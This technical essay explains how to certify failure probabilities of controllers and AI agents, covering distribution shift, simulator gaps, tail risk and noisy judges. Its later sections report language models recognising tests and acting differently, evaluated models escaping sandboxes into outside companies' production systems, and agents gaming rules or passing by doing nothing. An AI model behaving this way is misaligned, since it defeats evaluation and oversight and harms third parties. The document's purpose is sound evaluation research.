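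When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of sample sizes and models, forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. These forecasts can help a developer decide where to look for problems, but a method that underestimates the risk in about a third of cases can't serve as a 95% upper bound. The extrapolation also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

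### Evidence that would settle a given α

A few thousand independent runs are enough to certify α = 0.01 or 0.001, so the choice of priors and proposals is hardly worth arguing about. It becomes disputed at smaller α, where counting failures directly is too expensive. If one run of an LLM agent costs a dollar, certifying α = 10⁻⁴ costs about $30,000 and α = 10⁻⁶ about $3 million.

A developer who wants to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with fewer runs than plain counting needs could first show that the accelerated method agrees with plain counting on the same controller, for failures common enough to count. A harder test is to have somebody else plant several rare faults of known probability and see whether the method finds them all. Passing would not prove that the method finds the controller's natural faults, but missing a planted fault would be a good reason to reject the estimate.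 Different proposal distributions should also give similar estimates. If one gives a much higher estimate, it has probably reached a kind of failure that the others undersample.

No feasible test can show whether a real-time system meets a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need software this reliable. The British nuclear rule does this by allowing no claim of a software failure probability below 10⁻⁴ and relying on separate safety mechanisms for the rest.

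The separate mechanism needs its own evidence. Suppose the controller fails in one run in 10,000 and a backup is supposed to catch 99% of those failures, for a combined α of 10⁻⁶. To establish the 99% figure, engineers would have to observe 299 controller failures and find that the backup caught them all, which would take about three million runs. Certifying 10⁻⁶ for the whole system directly would take as many. The backup saves testing only if engineers can create the controller's failures on demand in realistic proportions, or can prove that the backup works however the controller fails.

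## Whether the evaluation distribution can stand for deployment

Realistic proportions matter for every certificate, not only for tests of a backup, because a failure probability is an average over D. If the mix of situations changes, the average changes too, even when the controller behaves as it did in the test.

### Where D comes from

Records of past operation are an obvious starting point. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) studies three controllers trained by reinforcement learning and includes recordings in its normal test data. For Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, the data consist of 375 traces from American broadband connections and 425 from Norwegian mobile networks. But records contain only what happened during the recording period. If the wholesaler's bank withdraws its credit line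 once in 50 years on average, five years of records have a 90% chance of containing no withdrawal.

Testers with a simulator can go beyond the log by drawing each parameter from a range, but they must choose the range and the probabilities within it. Suppose they draw yearly sales growth uniformly between −30% and +30%. Sales then fall by more than 20% in one simulated year out of six, which is far too often for most firms. If they also draw payment delays independently of sales, years with both falling sales and late payment become too rare, because a recession causes both.

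Hand-written scenarios capture what experienced people worry about, but they don't show how likely each situation is. If 20 of 50 scenarios are emergencies, the pass rate applies to a deployment in which 40% of situations are emergencies. A fixed list of seeds makes a test easy to repeat, but the certificate covers only the average over that list, as with the 256 starting layouts in the navigation study.

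### A true certificate that fails in use

Suppose the wholesaler's controller goes broke in 0.1% of ordinary years and in 50% of stress years, when demand falls and customers pay late. If D contains 1% stress years, the failure probability is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6%

A certificate at α = 1% is therefore true. If 5% of years in use are stress years, the failure probability becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.6%

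The controller and its behaviour in each kind of year are unchanged. More test runs drawn from D would only confirm the 0.6%. The controller exceeds the 1% limit once stress years make up more than 1.8% of the total. A test of 299 simulated years contains about three stress years, so the evidence about the firm's main danger comes from about three runs.

### Bounding the difference

A simple inequality limits how much worse deployment can be. Let f(ω) be the probability that a run fails in situation ω, and let d(ω) and d′(ω) be the probabilities of that situation in the evaluation and in deployment. Then

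deployment failure = Σ d(ω) f(ω) + Σ [d′(ω) − d(ω)] f(ω)

The first sum is the evaluation failure probability. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the second sum is largest when the controller always fails in situations that have become more common and never fails in the others. It then equals the total probability that the more common situations have gained, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Hence

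deployment failure ≤ evaluation failure + total variation distance

The share of stress years has risen by four percentage points, so the wholesaler's failure probability in use is at most 0.6% + 4% = 4.6%. The actual probability is lower, at 2.6%, mainly because the controller fails in only half of the additional stress years.

The bound applies without knowing where the controller fails, but it is often too loose to be useful. To keep the wholesaler within 1%, the distance could be at most 0.4 percentage points, and the distance grows with the length of the run. Suppose daily demand is normally distributed and independent from day to day, and its mean is a tenth of a standard deviation lower in deployment than in the test. The distance is then 4% for a single day but 57% for 250 days.

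Comparing only the shares of two groups can also miss part of the shift. If stress years are worse in deployment than in the simulator, the distance between the full distributions is larger than four points, and the failure rate could also rise by more than four points.

### Reweighting the test runs

Testers who know how the mix has changed can correct for it. As in importance sampling, they weight each run by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the run's situation in deployment divided by that situation's probability in D. A stress year gets a weight of 0.05/0.01 = 5 and an ordinary year gets 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The weighted failure probability is exactly 2.6%.

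The correction assumes covariate shift, meaning that a given situation is as dangerous in use as it was in the test. It also requires that every situation that can occur in use had some chance of appearing in D. If the simulator never produces a credit withdrawal, for example, reweighting the test results cannot account for one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, apply reweighting when the ratios are unknown. They learn a temporal-logic formula that sorts trajectories into two classes, such as normal and abnormal operation of a ship's propulsion system. They start with nominal data, then refine the formula on a small set of deployment trajectories. To estimate a trajectory's weight, they compare its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in each dataset. A shorter distance in the deployment data means such trajectories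 are more common there. They then use the weights to compute a conformal threshold.

The coverage guarantee holds for the ideal weights, but the estimated weights can be far off because the formula raises the ratio of the two distances to the power of the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, a 10% error in that ratio changes the weight by a factor of 2.6. The method also caps large weights to keep the results stable. In the wholesaler's case, a cap of 3 would lower the estimated failure probability from 2.6% to 1.6%, because only the stress years have weights above the cap.

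Wang and colleagues track the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A low value shows that a few runs dominate, but the measure can overstate how precisely the runs measure rare failures. If the wholesaler has 1,000 runs, ten of them stress years, the effective sample size is 861. Yet the ten stress years determine almost the whole estimate, and its standard error is 0.8 percentage points, about what 400 runs drawn directly from deployment would give.

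The refined formula had a reported error rate of 0.07 on ship trajectories from deployment, compared with 0.05 for a formula trained directly on deployment data. For a simulated robot placing a block in a basket, the rates were 0.015 and 0.0125. The paper defines these rates as fractions, but the same table lists 1.25 and 8.55 for the nominal data, so it probably mixes fractions and percentages. After refinement, weighted and ordinary conformal prediction gave nearly the same results, so the experiments support collecting deployment data more than they support reweighting. A 95% guarantee of this kind is about classifying trajectories correctly, not about the controller's safety.

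If a tester can tell the groups apart beforehand, it is simpler to test each one separately and publish both failure probabilities. Each customer can then combine them using its own share of stress years.

### Guarantees for a whole set of distributions

If nobody knows the deployment distribution, engineers can try to prove the guarantee for every distribution close to D. They often measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

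A sturdier controller lets cash fall below $20,000 in only 0.4% of evaluation years. If the distribution of the year's lowest balance in deployment is within a Wasserstein distance of $100 of the distribution in evaluation, the evaluation balances can be shifted to match the deployment distribution by an average of about $100 at most. At most 0.5% of them can then shift by $20,000 or more. An insolvent year must either have had a balance below $20,000 in evaluation or have shifted at least that far, so the failure probability is at most 0.9% for every deployment distribution within $100.

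The approach suits small, widespread changes, such as slightly lower demand every day, for which the total variation bound is useless. It works poorly when the change is concentrated in a few extreme years. If stress lowers the minimum balance by $60,000 on average, raising the share of stress years from 1% to 5% moves the distribution by about $2,400, and the 0.5% in the calculation becomes 12%.

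The remaining problem is to show that the real distribution lies within the stated distance. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) designs a controller to keep it there. Engineers start with a known model of the vehicle, but the real vehicle is also subject to forces and noise that they cannot describe exactly. An adaptive component compensates for these as the vehicle moves. The paper proves that the distribution of the real state then always stays within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the model's distribution. Engineers can calculate this distance beforehand without sampling the real distribution, which would be hard to do because the controller observes only one state at each moment. The proof assumes that the known model is stable without noise and that the unknown effects grow no faster than stated limits.

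This method builds on L1 adaptive control, which has flown on a small-scale NASA aircraft and a Learjet. Those flights didn't test the new distributional guarantee, which is a theoretical result.

*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distance to plan routes around moving obstacles. The method adds a second distance for uncertainty about the obstacles, estimated from sensor data, and chooses a plan whose collision probability is at most β for every distribution within the combined distance. The guarantee applies to each planning instant separately and doesn't cover the time in between. With β = 0.001 and 250 instants, the probability of a collision at one or more of them could be as high as 25%.

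### Declared operating conditions

Engineers can also limit the certificate to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed the system, and add a monitor that detects when the system leaves those conditions. If the wholesaler's certificate excludes stress years, the failure probability within the domain is 0.1%, however common stress years are.

The firm must also survive the years outside the domain. If 5% of years are stress years and a manager who takes over in time always saves the firm, the monitor has to detect at least 64% of stress years in time to keep the total failure probability within 1%. If it detects 90%, the total is 0.35%.

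*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adapts when conditions leave its operational design domain. In the paper's example, an autonomous ship classifies its surroundings by the number of nearby vessels of two types and the shortest time to a collision. Tests provide the probabilities of moving from one situation to another or to a failure, and a model checker calculates the risk from each situation. At sea, the program updates the probabilities from new observations. If the risk becomes too high, the program blocks the most dangerous situation, which means the ship makes a crash stop there, and recalculates the risk. It repeats this until the model meets the requirements or four situations are blocked.

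The group randomly perturbed the transition probabilities to create 20 variants of the model. A fixed controller violated a requirement in all 20, and the adaptive method avoided violations in 14. But the requirements were very lenient. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of a near collision only had to be below 0.95, and the probability of having too little time to react below 0.99. A constant near-collision risk of 5.8% per situation would just reach the first limit.

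The model also never leaves a blocked situation, so it counts no failure after a crash stop, even though another ship could still hit the stationary vessel. The experiment shows that the program can find and block risky situations in a model, but it doesn't show that the ship would be safe.

### Searching for the worst case

Worst-case search does not use an evaluation distribution. Hè and colleagues use one learning program to look for network conditions in which another, the controller, performs badly. The search maximises regret, which is how far the controller's performance falls below that of the best of several established methods under the same conditions. If the search only minimised the controller's performance, it would find outages, in which every controller fails.

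On normal traces, Sage, which decides how fast to send data, was 1.7% behind the best established method, and Park, which distributes jobs among servers, was 0.3% behind. In the conditions the search found, the gaps were 63.8% and 43.5%. In one scenario with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a widely used conventional method, because Sage slowed down sharply after each loss.

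The group then compared the controller's decisions with those of the better method and derived simple rules for correcting them. A rule changes an action only if the current measurements match a known risky pattern. The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the worst-case gaps without worsening performance on normal traces. Rules derived from these scenarios also helped in difficult conditions found by other search methods.

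A search like this can disprove a claim that the controller always performs well, but it doesn't show how often the bad conditions occur. For the two-group wholesaler, it would find the stress years and report a 50% failure rate, but it wouldn't show whether those years make up 1% or 5% of the total. Hè and colleagues prove that the gap they find is close to the largest possible one if both the search and the reference methods are close to optimal. Without a bound on the search's error, finding no failures is only weak evidence that there are none.

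Regret is also the wrong target for many guardrails. If no buyer could have saved the firm in a given year, the controller's regret is zero, but the firm is still insolvent and the year still counts against α. The operator also decides which conditions the search may consider. A limit on packet loss keeps the scenarios realistic only if packet loss on the real network stays within that limit.

### When the controller changes its surroundings

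So far we have assumed that the deployment distribution is independent of the controller. In practice, a controller's actions affect what it encounters next. When Sage sends data faster, queues lengthen and packets get lost, which changes its next measurements.

This feedback is harmless to the certificate if the simulator reproduces it. Each simulated year then includes the effects of the wholesaler's own orders on its stock and cash, and D only has to describe what the controller can't influence. Problems arise when testers wrongly treat something as outside the controller's influence. Suppose the simulator's delivery times come from records of a human buyer who placed small weekly orders. If the controller places large orders at irregular intervals, the supplier may deliver later, but the simulator will still draw the old delivery times. Gahlawat and colleagues list this difference between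 the policy that generated the data and the policy in use as one source of distribution shift.

Other people and programs may also respond to the controller. Hakobyan and colleagues assume that obstacles do not react to the vehicle. This is reasonable for falling rocks, but pedestrians step back from an approaching car, and some drivers take advantage of a car that always gives way. Hè and colleagues run each controller in its own isolated network and leave fairness between competing data streams to future work, so their results don't show how other traffic would respond to Sage.

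Some responses appear only when many people use the same controller. Suppose twenty customers of one supplier install it, and a rise in forecast demand makes each of them order an extra 5% of the supplier's monthly output. The supplier then has to deliver twice its monthly output. A trial at one firm would not have revealed this, and reweighting the old records can't correct for it, because they contain no month in which all twenty customers ordered extra together.

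### Which simulated successes survive

Even with the right mix of situations, a run that succeeds in simulation may fail in reality. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured how often this happens in a smart home. They ran the same commands, such as switching off a light, in the simulator SimuHome and on real devices, and used a camera to observe the lights. They counted a session's camera observations only if a test beforehand showed that the camera could distinguish on from off.

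Success was checked in four ways. The completion check passes if the state returned with the finished command is already the requested one. The reported-state check uses the state shown by the home's software after a set delay, and the observable-effect check uses the camera image at that moment. The settled check is made later, once the device has had time to respond. The table shows how many passes turned into failures on the physical devices. The passes came from SimuHome, except in the last column, where they came from the home's own software with virtual devices.

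| Check | Fixed commands, 240 passes | Live agent, 32 passes | New sensor-to-lamp task, 132 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 240 | 32 | not tested |
| Reported state | 20 | 4 | 53 |
| Observable effect | 42 | 12 | 38 |
| Settled state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 240 fixed-command trials, the camera check failed only when it was made within a quarter of a second of switching a light off. The real lamp took time to go dark, while the simulated one changed at once. The failure rate of 42 in 240 (17.5%) depends on the delays the group chose to test, so it is not the failure rate of an ordinary smart home. The settled check never failed. If the trials were independent, the zero-failure rule would bound its failure probability at 1.2%, but they all took place in one home.

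This gap is different from a change in the mix of situations, and reweighting can't close it, because the simulator is wrong about what happens in a given situation. It adds a term of its own:

physical failure ≤ simulated failure + probability of passing in simulation but failing physically

If a simulated test certifies a failure probability of 1%, but 17.5% of the cases that pass in simulation fail physically, the physical failure probability could be about 18%.

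A second simulator agreed with the first on every trial that both could evaluate, so comparing them gave no warning of the physical failures. At two other sites, the checks that the instruments could perform found no false passes in 200 trials, but the cameras there couldn't time changes of less than a second. Both sites used relays that report a new state only after the device has confirmed it, which explains why the reported state was reliable.

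The failures were partly predictable. Zhan and colleagues recorded failure rates by type of check, switching direction and task, then froze these rates before testing a new task. Forecasts from these rates beat a simpler baseline in all eleven sessions. But a table of each device's past delays beat the forecasts in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. Engineers can use such forecasts to decide which simulated passes to check on real devices.

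### Language models that recognise a test

An agent built on a language model may be able to tell a test from real use. If it behaves differently as a result, even testing it on a perfect copy of the deployment tasks gives the wrong failure probability.

Suppose an agent violates a guardrail in 0.1% of the runs it classifies as tests and 3% of the runs it classifies as real. It classifies 90% of tests correctly but mistakes 20% of real runs for tests. It then violates the guardrail in 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39% of test runs and 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.42% of real runs. Testers who compared only the mix of tasks would find no difference between testing and deployment.

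*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish evaluations from real use. The models read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about whether each was a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one can work badly for another. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

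Part of the score may come from incidental differences between the two sets. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest in both sets came from agents that act over many steps. Which model had written a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated text by Claude models the most realistic. Li and colleagues partly adjust for this effect of the writing model.

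The scores also show why the total variation bound is little help here. If the total variation distance between two sets of transcripts is t, no classifier can separate them with an AUROC above 1 − (1 − t)²/2. An AUROC of 0.89 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.53, and even 0.76 requires at least 0.31.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a simple classifier can separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every case. The activations therefore contain this information, but the models may not use it. Statements in a model's written reasoning are more direct evidence. According to Li and colleagues, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs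 involving scheming, and Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models recognise a test, because they can do so without mentioning it.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often a model took covert actions by inserting or removing remarks about testing in its reasoning. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal sense of being tested and found that the effects differed between models in size and even direction. Across models, remarks about being tested often accompany safer behaviour, but this may be because some prompts encourage both.

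However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a certificate is wrong. Testers also can't correct for the effect of recognising a test by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate, because the effect can go in either direction. A model may even behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

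Anthropic and other developers have responded by suppressing the internal activations associated with being tested, then measuring behaviour again. Li and colleagues report that this changes safety-related behaviour. The method is a useful check for hidden differences, but the altered model is a different controller from the one customers will use, so its failure probability can't simply go into the certificate.

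A second response is to build tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. When Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages, the original model's identity still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, so such conversations keep traces of the original model. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator took a stricter position and declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

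### Deployment data that would settle it

The wholesaler's certificate holds as long as stress years make up less than 1.8% of the total and the failure rates within each group are right. A vendor can check the first condition without observing any failures. If it collects 800 randomly chosen firm-years and only eight are stress years, it can be 95% confident that the share is below 1.8%, provided that the firm-years are independent. A recession that hits every customer at once would make them dependent, so the records should cover many years as well as many firms.

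To check the failure rates too, the vendor has to apply the same φ to real runs. If it draws 299 independent runs at random from actual use and none fails, it can certify α = 0.01 for that period without relying on D. The sample has to include runs in which a monitor or a person intervened, and the log has to record which version of the controller was in use.

For simulators, the most useful data are pairs in which the same situation occurs once in simulation and once in reality. Bounding the share of simulated passes that fail physically at 1% requires 299 pairs in which both runs pass, with no physical failures after a simulated pass, for each property and each delay covered by the certificate.

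For language-model agents, testers need to compare the same kinds of task in tests and in real use, and judge both with the same program. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.39% and 2.42% in the example requires roughly 520 test runs and 520 real runs. If the agent violates the guardrail more often in real use even though the tasks match, one possible cause is that it recognizes when it is being tested. Altering the cues that reveal a test would help confirm this.

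Shift caused by the controller itself is the hardest to measure, because it may appear only after many firms have adopted the controller. A vendor could introduce the controller to regions in a random sequence and compare delivery times and prices between regions that have it and regions that don't yet. The two groups would have to use different suppliers, since otherwise the controller's orders would affect both.

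## What a probability over whole traces leaves out

Suppose the vendor collects all this data, and it confirms that the controller fails in at most 1% of firm-years in actual use. The certificate is valid and D is right, but a particular customer can still be certain to go bankrupt, and the vendor can still lose half its customers in one year.

### Groups that always fail

Suppose that 0.8% of the vendor's customers are importers whose goods spend three months at sea. The controller bankrupts every one of them within a year, and it bankrupts other firms in 0.1% of years. The overall failure probability is

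0.008 × 1 + 0.992 × 0.001 = 0.9%

so the certificate at α = 1% is true, and it is useless to an importer.

An overall certificate does limit the failure probability in large groups. If a group makes up a share w of D, its failure probability can be at most α/w, because otherwise its failures alone would push the overall probability above α. At α = 1%, the limit is 5% for a group containing a fifth of all customers and 50% for one containing 2%, but there is no limit for a group containing less than 1%.

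A separate bound for each customer's exact situation would be better, but no method can provide useful ones from test runs alone. Suppose one controller is flawless, and a second is identical except that it always fails in one particular situation, which has a one in a million chance of being drawn. A method that is valid for every controller must give the second one a bound of 100% for that situation in at least 95% of tests. But a test of 299 runs has only a 0.03% chance of including the situation. In all other tests, the two controllers produce the same data and so receive the same bound. The method must therefore give the flawless controller a bound of 100% for that situation too, in at least 94.97% of tests.

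The same argument applies to every other rare situation. When a situation includes continuous quantities such as the opening balance, each exact combination has probability zero, so more runs don't help. The conformal guarantees for monitors avoid the problem by averaging over situations. The Gaussian-process maps of adaptive flight controllers avoid it by relying on the assumption that similar situations lead to similar scores, and a tester has to justify that assumption.

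Guarantees for named groups are possible, and their cost is easy to calculate. Each group needs its own runs, and the vendor has to divide δ among the groups if it wants all the bounds to hold together. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Groups | Clean runs per group | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 1,024 | 988 | 1,011,712 |

The last row shows how many runs are needed to cover every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as importer or not and seasonal or not. Most of the increase comes from having to fill every group with runs, and little of it comes from dividing δ.

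The shares of δ can be unequal. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses unequal shares when testing successive batches of control strategies. A vendor could give a larger share to groups whose runs are expensive.

If the runs have to come from random customers, small groups require many draws. A group that makes up 2% of customers takes 26,400 draws on average to produce 528 runs. The vendor must also name the groups before it looks at the results. If its engineers notice only afterwards that most of the failures involve importers, they need fresh runs to bound the importers' risk.

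A certificate should therefore list each group's share of D, number of runs and failure bound. A customer outside these groups can still calculate α/w.

### How bad the failures are

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs of Anthropic's Claude models. In three of them, the models got onto the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered the production systems of three organisations. If the runs were independent, three failures would give a 95% upper bound of 0.0055% on the failure probability, which is low enough to certify α = 0.01%. But that bound is based on a pass/fail count, which treats breaking into an outside company the same as any other failure.

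The probability of bankruptcy doesn't measure how much creditors lose. Suppose two controllers each bankrupt the wholesaler in 1% of years. Under controller A, creditors lose $50,000 in every bankruptcy. Under controller B, they lose $50,000 in 0.9% of years and $5 million in the other 0.1%.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of insolvency | 1% | 1% |
| 99.5% quantile of the loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
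| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $50,000 | $545,000 |

The 99.5% quantile (the value at risk at that level) doesn't distinguish the controllers, because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Only a quantile above 99.9% would show the difference, and nobody would know to choose one without already suspecting the $5 million loss. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst 1% of years, is eleven times as high for B because it includes the largest losses in proportion to their probability.

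Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, bound both measures from samples using the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For every amount x, the tester calculates the share of runs with a loss of at most x. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these shares are within

Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / 2k )

of the true probabilities, where k is the number of runs. This gives a band around the whole distribution, and any quantile can be read off its two edges. One δ covers all quantiles and the CVaR together, so a tester can look at as many of them as she likes.

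With 100,000 runs and δ = 0.05, Δ is 0.43 percentage points, so the lower and upper bounds on the 99.5% quantile are the sample's 99.07% and 99.93% quantiles. If the sample matches the true shares, both bounds are $50,000 for A, while the interval for B runs from $50,000 to $5 million. B's wide interval is a useful warning even though A and B have the same true quantile.

The CVaR is harder to bound. The band leaves room for a probability of Δ beyond anything in the sample, and the tester has to assume that the loss there is as large as possible. If creditors can never lose more than $5 million, the upper bound for controller A is

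0.43 × $5,000,000 + 0.57 × $50,000 ≈ $2.2 million

although its true value is $50,000. As with average costs, there is no upper bound without a known maximum. Budde and colleagues don't meet this difficulty because they average the lowest outcomes of a quantity that can't be negative. In one of their benchmarks, a model with 17 billion states, 1,000 runs put the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes between 7.28 and 9.21. For the average of all outcomes, they could give only a lower bound.

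The DKW band is equally wide everywhere, which is wasteful when only the extreme losses matter. Lowering A's bound to $100,000 would take about 180 million runs with the band, but far fewer with a second guardrail. If none of 29,956 runs has a loss above $50,000, the zero-failure rule limits the probability of such a loss to 0.01%. At most a hundredth of the worst 1% of years can then cost $5 million, so the CVaR is at most $99,500. The tester must choose the $50,000 threshold before seeing the runs.

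For guardrails with a small α, the most practical addition to the certificate is a second failure probability, for a much worse event. The CVaR is also worth adding when a maximum loss is known, and the certificate should state that maximum.

### Controllers that pass by doing nothing

A wholesaler with plenty of cash can stay solvent for a year by never ordering anything. In the navigation study by Khilji and colleagues, 59% of the runs counted as successful hit the time limit without reaching a goal.

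Rules with a trigger are especially easy to satisfy vacuously. The rule "if cash falls below $10,000, it returns to that level within five days" holds in every year when cash stays at or above $10,000. If only ten of 299 clean runs contain such a fall, the test shows with 95% confidence that recovery fails after at most 26% of falls. The certificate should give the number of runs in which the trigger occurred, because that is the sample size for the rule.

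A controller can also satisfy a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. If every order above $20,000 needs the manager's approval, a controller can avoid this by placing three orders of $19,000. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between what people want and what they have written down the requirement gap. In one of their examples, an optimiser had to balance the load across the parts of a neural network, called experts, and it met its objective by sending some experts no traffic. The solution was to require that every expert receives work.

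The gap can have serious consequences. In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested on cybersecurity tasks escaped its sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the reference solutions. The task rewarded obtaining the solutions but, according to Krentsel and colleagues, didn't state that the model had to derive them inside the test environment.

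They argue that nobody can certify in general that this gap is closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it. For example, a manager may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund. A program that predicts people's judgements doesn't solve the problem, since it can match every past judgement and still be wrong about the next case. Some narrow tasks are exceptions. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible input pairs, and its one required property can be written down completely.

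The conclusion follows partly from the definitions, because Krentsel and colleagues count anything written down as a requirement, never as the intent itself. Their practical point doesn't depend on those definitions. An agent that revises itself against a fixed test searches much faster than a human developer, so it is more likely to find whatever the requirements omit. Extra reviewing agents won't necessarily notice the omissions, because they work from the same incomplete requirements.

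Pairing the guardrail with a measure of task success catches the idle controller. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) score how well an agent's tool calls follow a prescribed procedure and report this alongside the accuracy of its answers. Their rules require some calls and forbid others, so an agent that does nothing scores badly on both measures. They also tried stopping a run after three violations of the same rule. This was the worst of three settings for four of the seven models, because a stopped agent can't recover and finish the procedure.

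Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) show in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* why the second measure is needed. One of their interventions replaces the agent's next action with one from a copy of the model told the rules but not the task. This copy could easily avoid violations by achieving nothing, so the researchers also measured task rewards. They found that their interventions reduced violations without a significant loss of reward.

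For the wholesaler, the certificate could make two statements about the same runs: the firm stays solvent in at least 99% of years, and in at least 90% of years it stays solvent and also delivers 95% of its orders on time. The second α can be larger because poor service does less harm than bankruptcy. The service condition should apply within each run, because a controller that alternates between idle years and reckless ones could look acceptable if the firm only compared average service with average solvency.

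### When the pass or fail is wrong

A program can read a bank balance without error, but somebody has to judge whether an agent gave a customer misleading advice. Suppose an agent fails in 4% of 1,000 runs and the judge misses half of the failures. The tester sees 20 failures instead of 40, calculates a 95% upper bound of about 2.9% on the failure rate, and wrongly certifies the agent at α = 3%. More runs make this worse, because the bound approaches 2% while the true failure rate is 4%.

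Many developers use language models as judges. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested some on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program created 300 faulty ones, each by making a single change to a correct run, so the right verdict was always known. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. In one of these, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

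A judge with 14 billion parameters that was given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four kinds. It flagged the corresponding correct runs exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. When the agent added an invented promise, the judge detected it in only 9 of 50 cases, and 8 of those involved the same sentence.

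A rule-based checker caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two kinds, which no rule covered. Counting a fault as caught if either the checker or the step-by-step judge flagged the run would have caught 259 of the 300 faults, and all 41 misses would have been invented promises. Adding rules can do harm. One new rule caught all the faults in which the agent had called the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original checker had passed. Mohammadi tested only two small models, and the smaller one flagged every correct run. The error rates therefore don't carry over to larger judges, but comparing results with those on matching correct runs would work for any judge.

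Alamdari and colleagues instead use a language model to identify which events occurred at each step, then a program to apply the temporal-logic formula. With a small model identifying the events, this method found violations at least as reliably as much larger models that judged whole logs. In a separate test, models had to decide whether one event eventually followed another. Small models began to make mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models did well on this test but worse on more complicated formulas.

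These models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the gap may now be smaller. The comparison also favours the formal method, because the correct answers came from the same program with perfect event labels. It doesn't test whether the formula expresses what people wanted. Event labels can also be wrong. If each day's label were correct with probability 0.98, independently, a 250-day run would contain at least one wrong label 99.4% of the time. For a rule that must always hold, a single wrong label can change the verdict on the whole run.

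High agreement between two labellers is weak evidence that either is right. If each passes 95% of runs at random, they still agree on about 90% of runs.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, testers can correct for them. Let TPR be the share of failed runs that the judge flags, and FPR the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. If the agent fails with probability p, the judge flags a share

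FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

of all runs. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, put α in place of p to get a new threshold for the flagged share. With TPR = 0.5, FPR = 0 and α = 3%, the threshold is 1.5%. The judge flagged 2% of the runs in the example, so the agent correctly receives no certificate.

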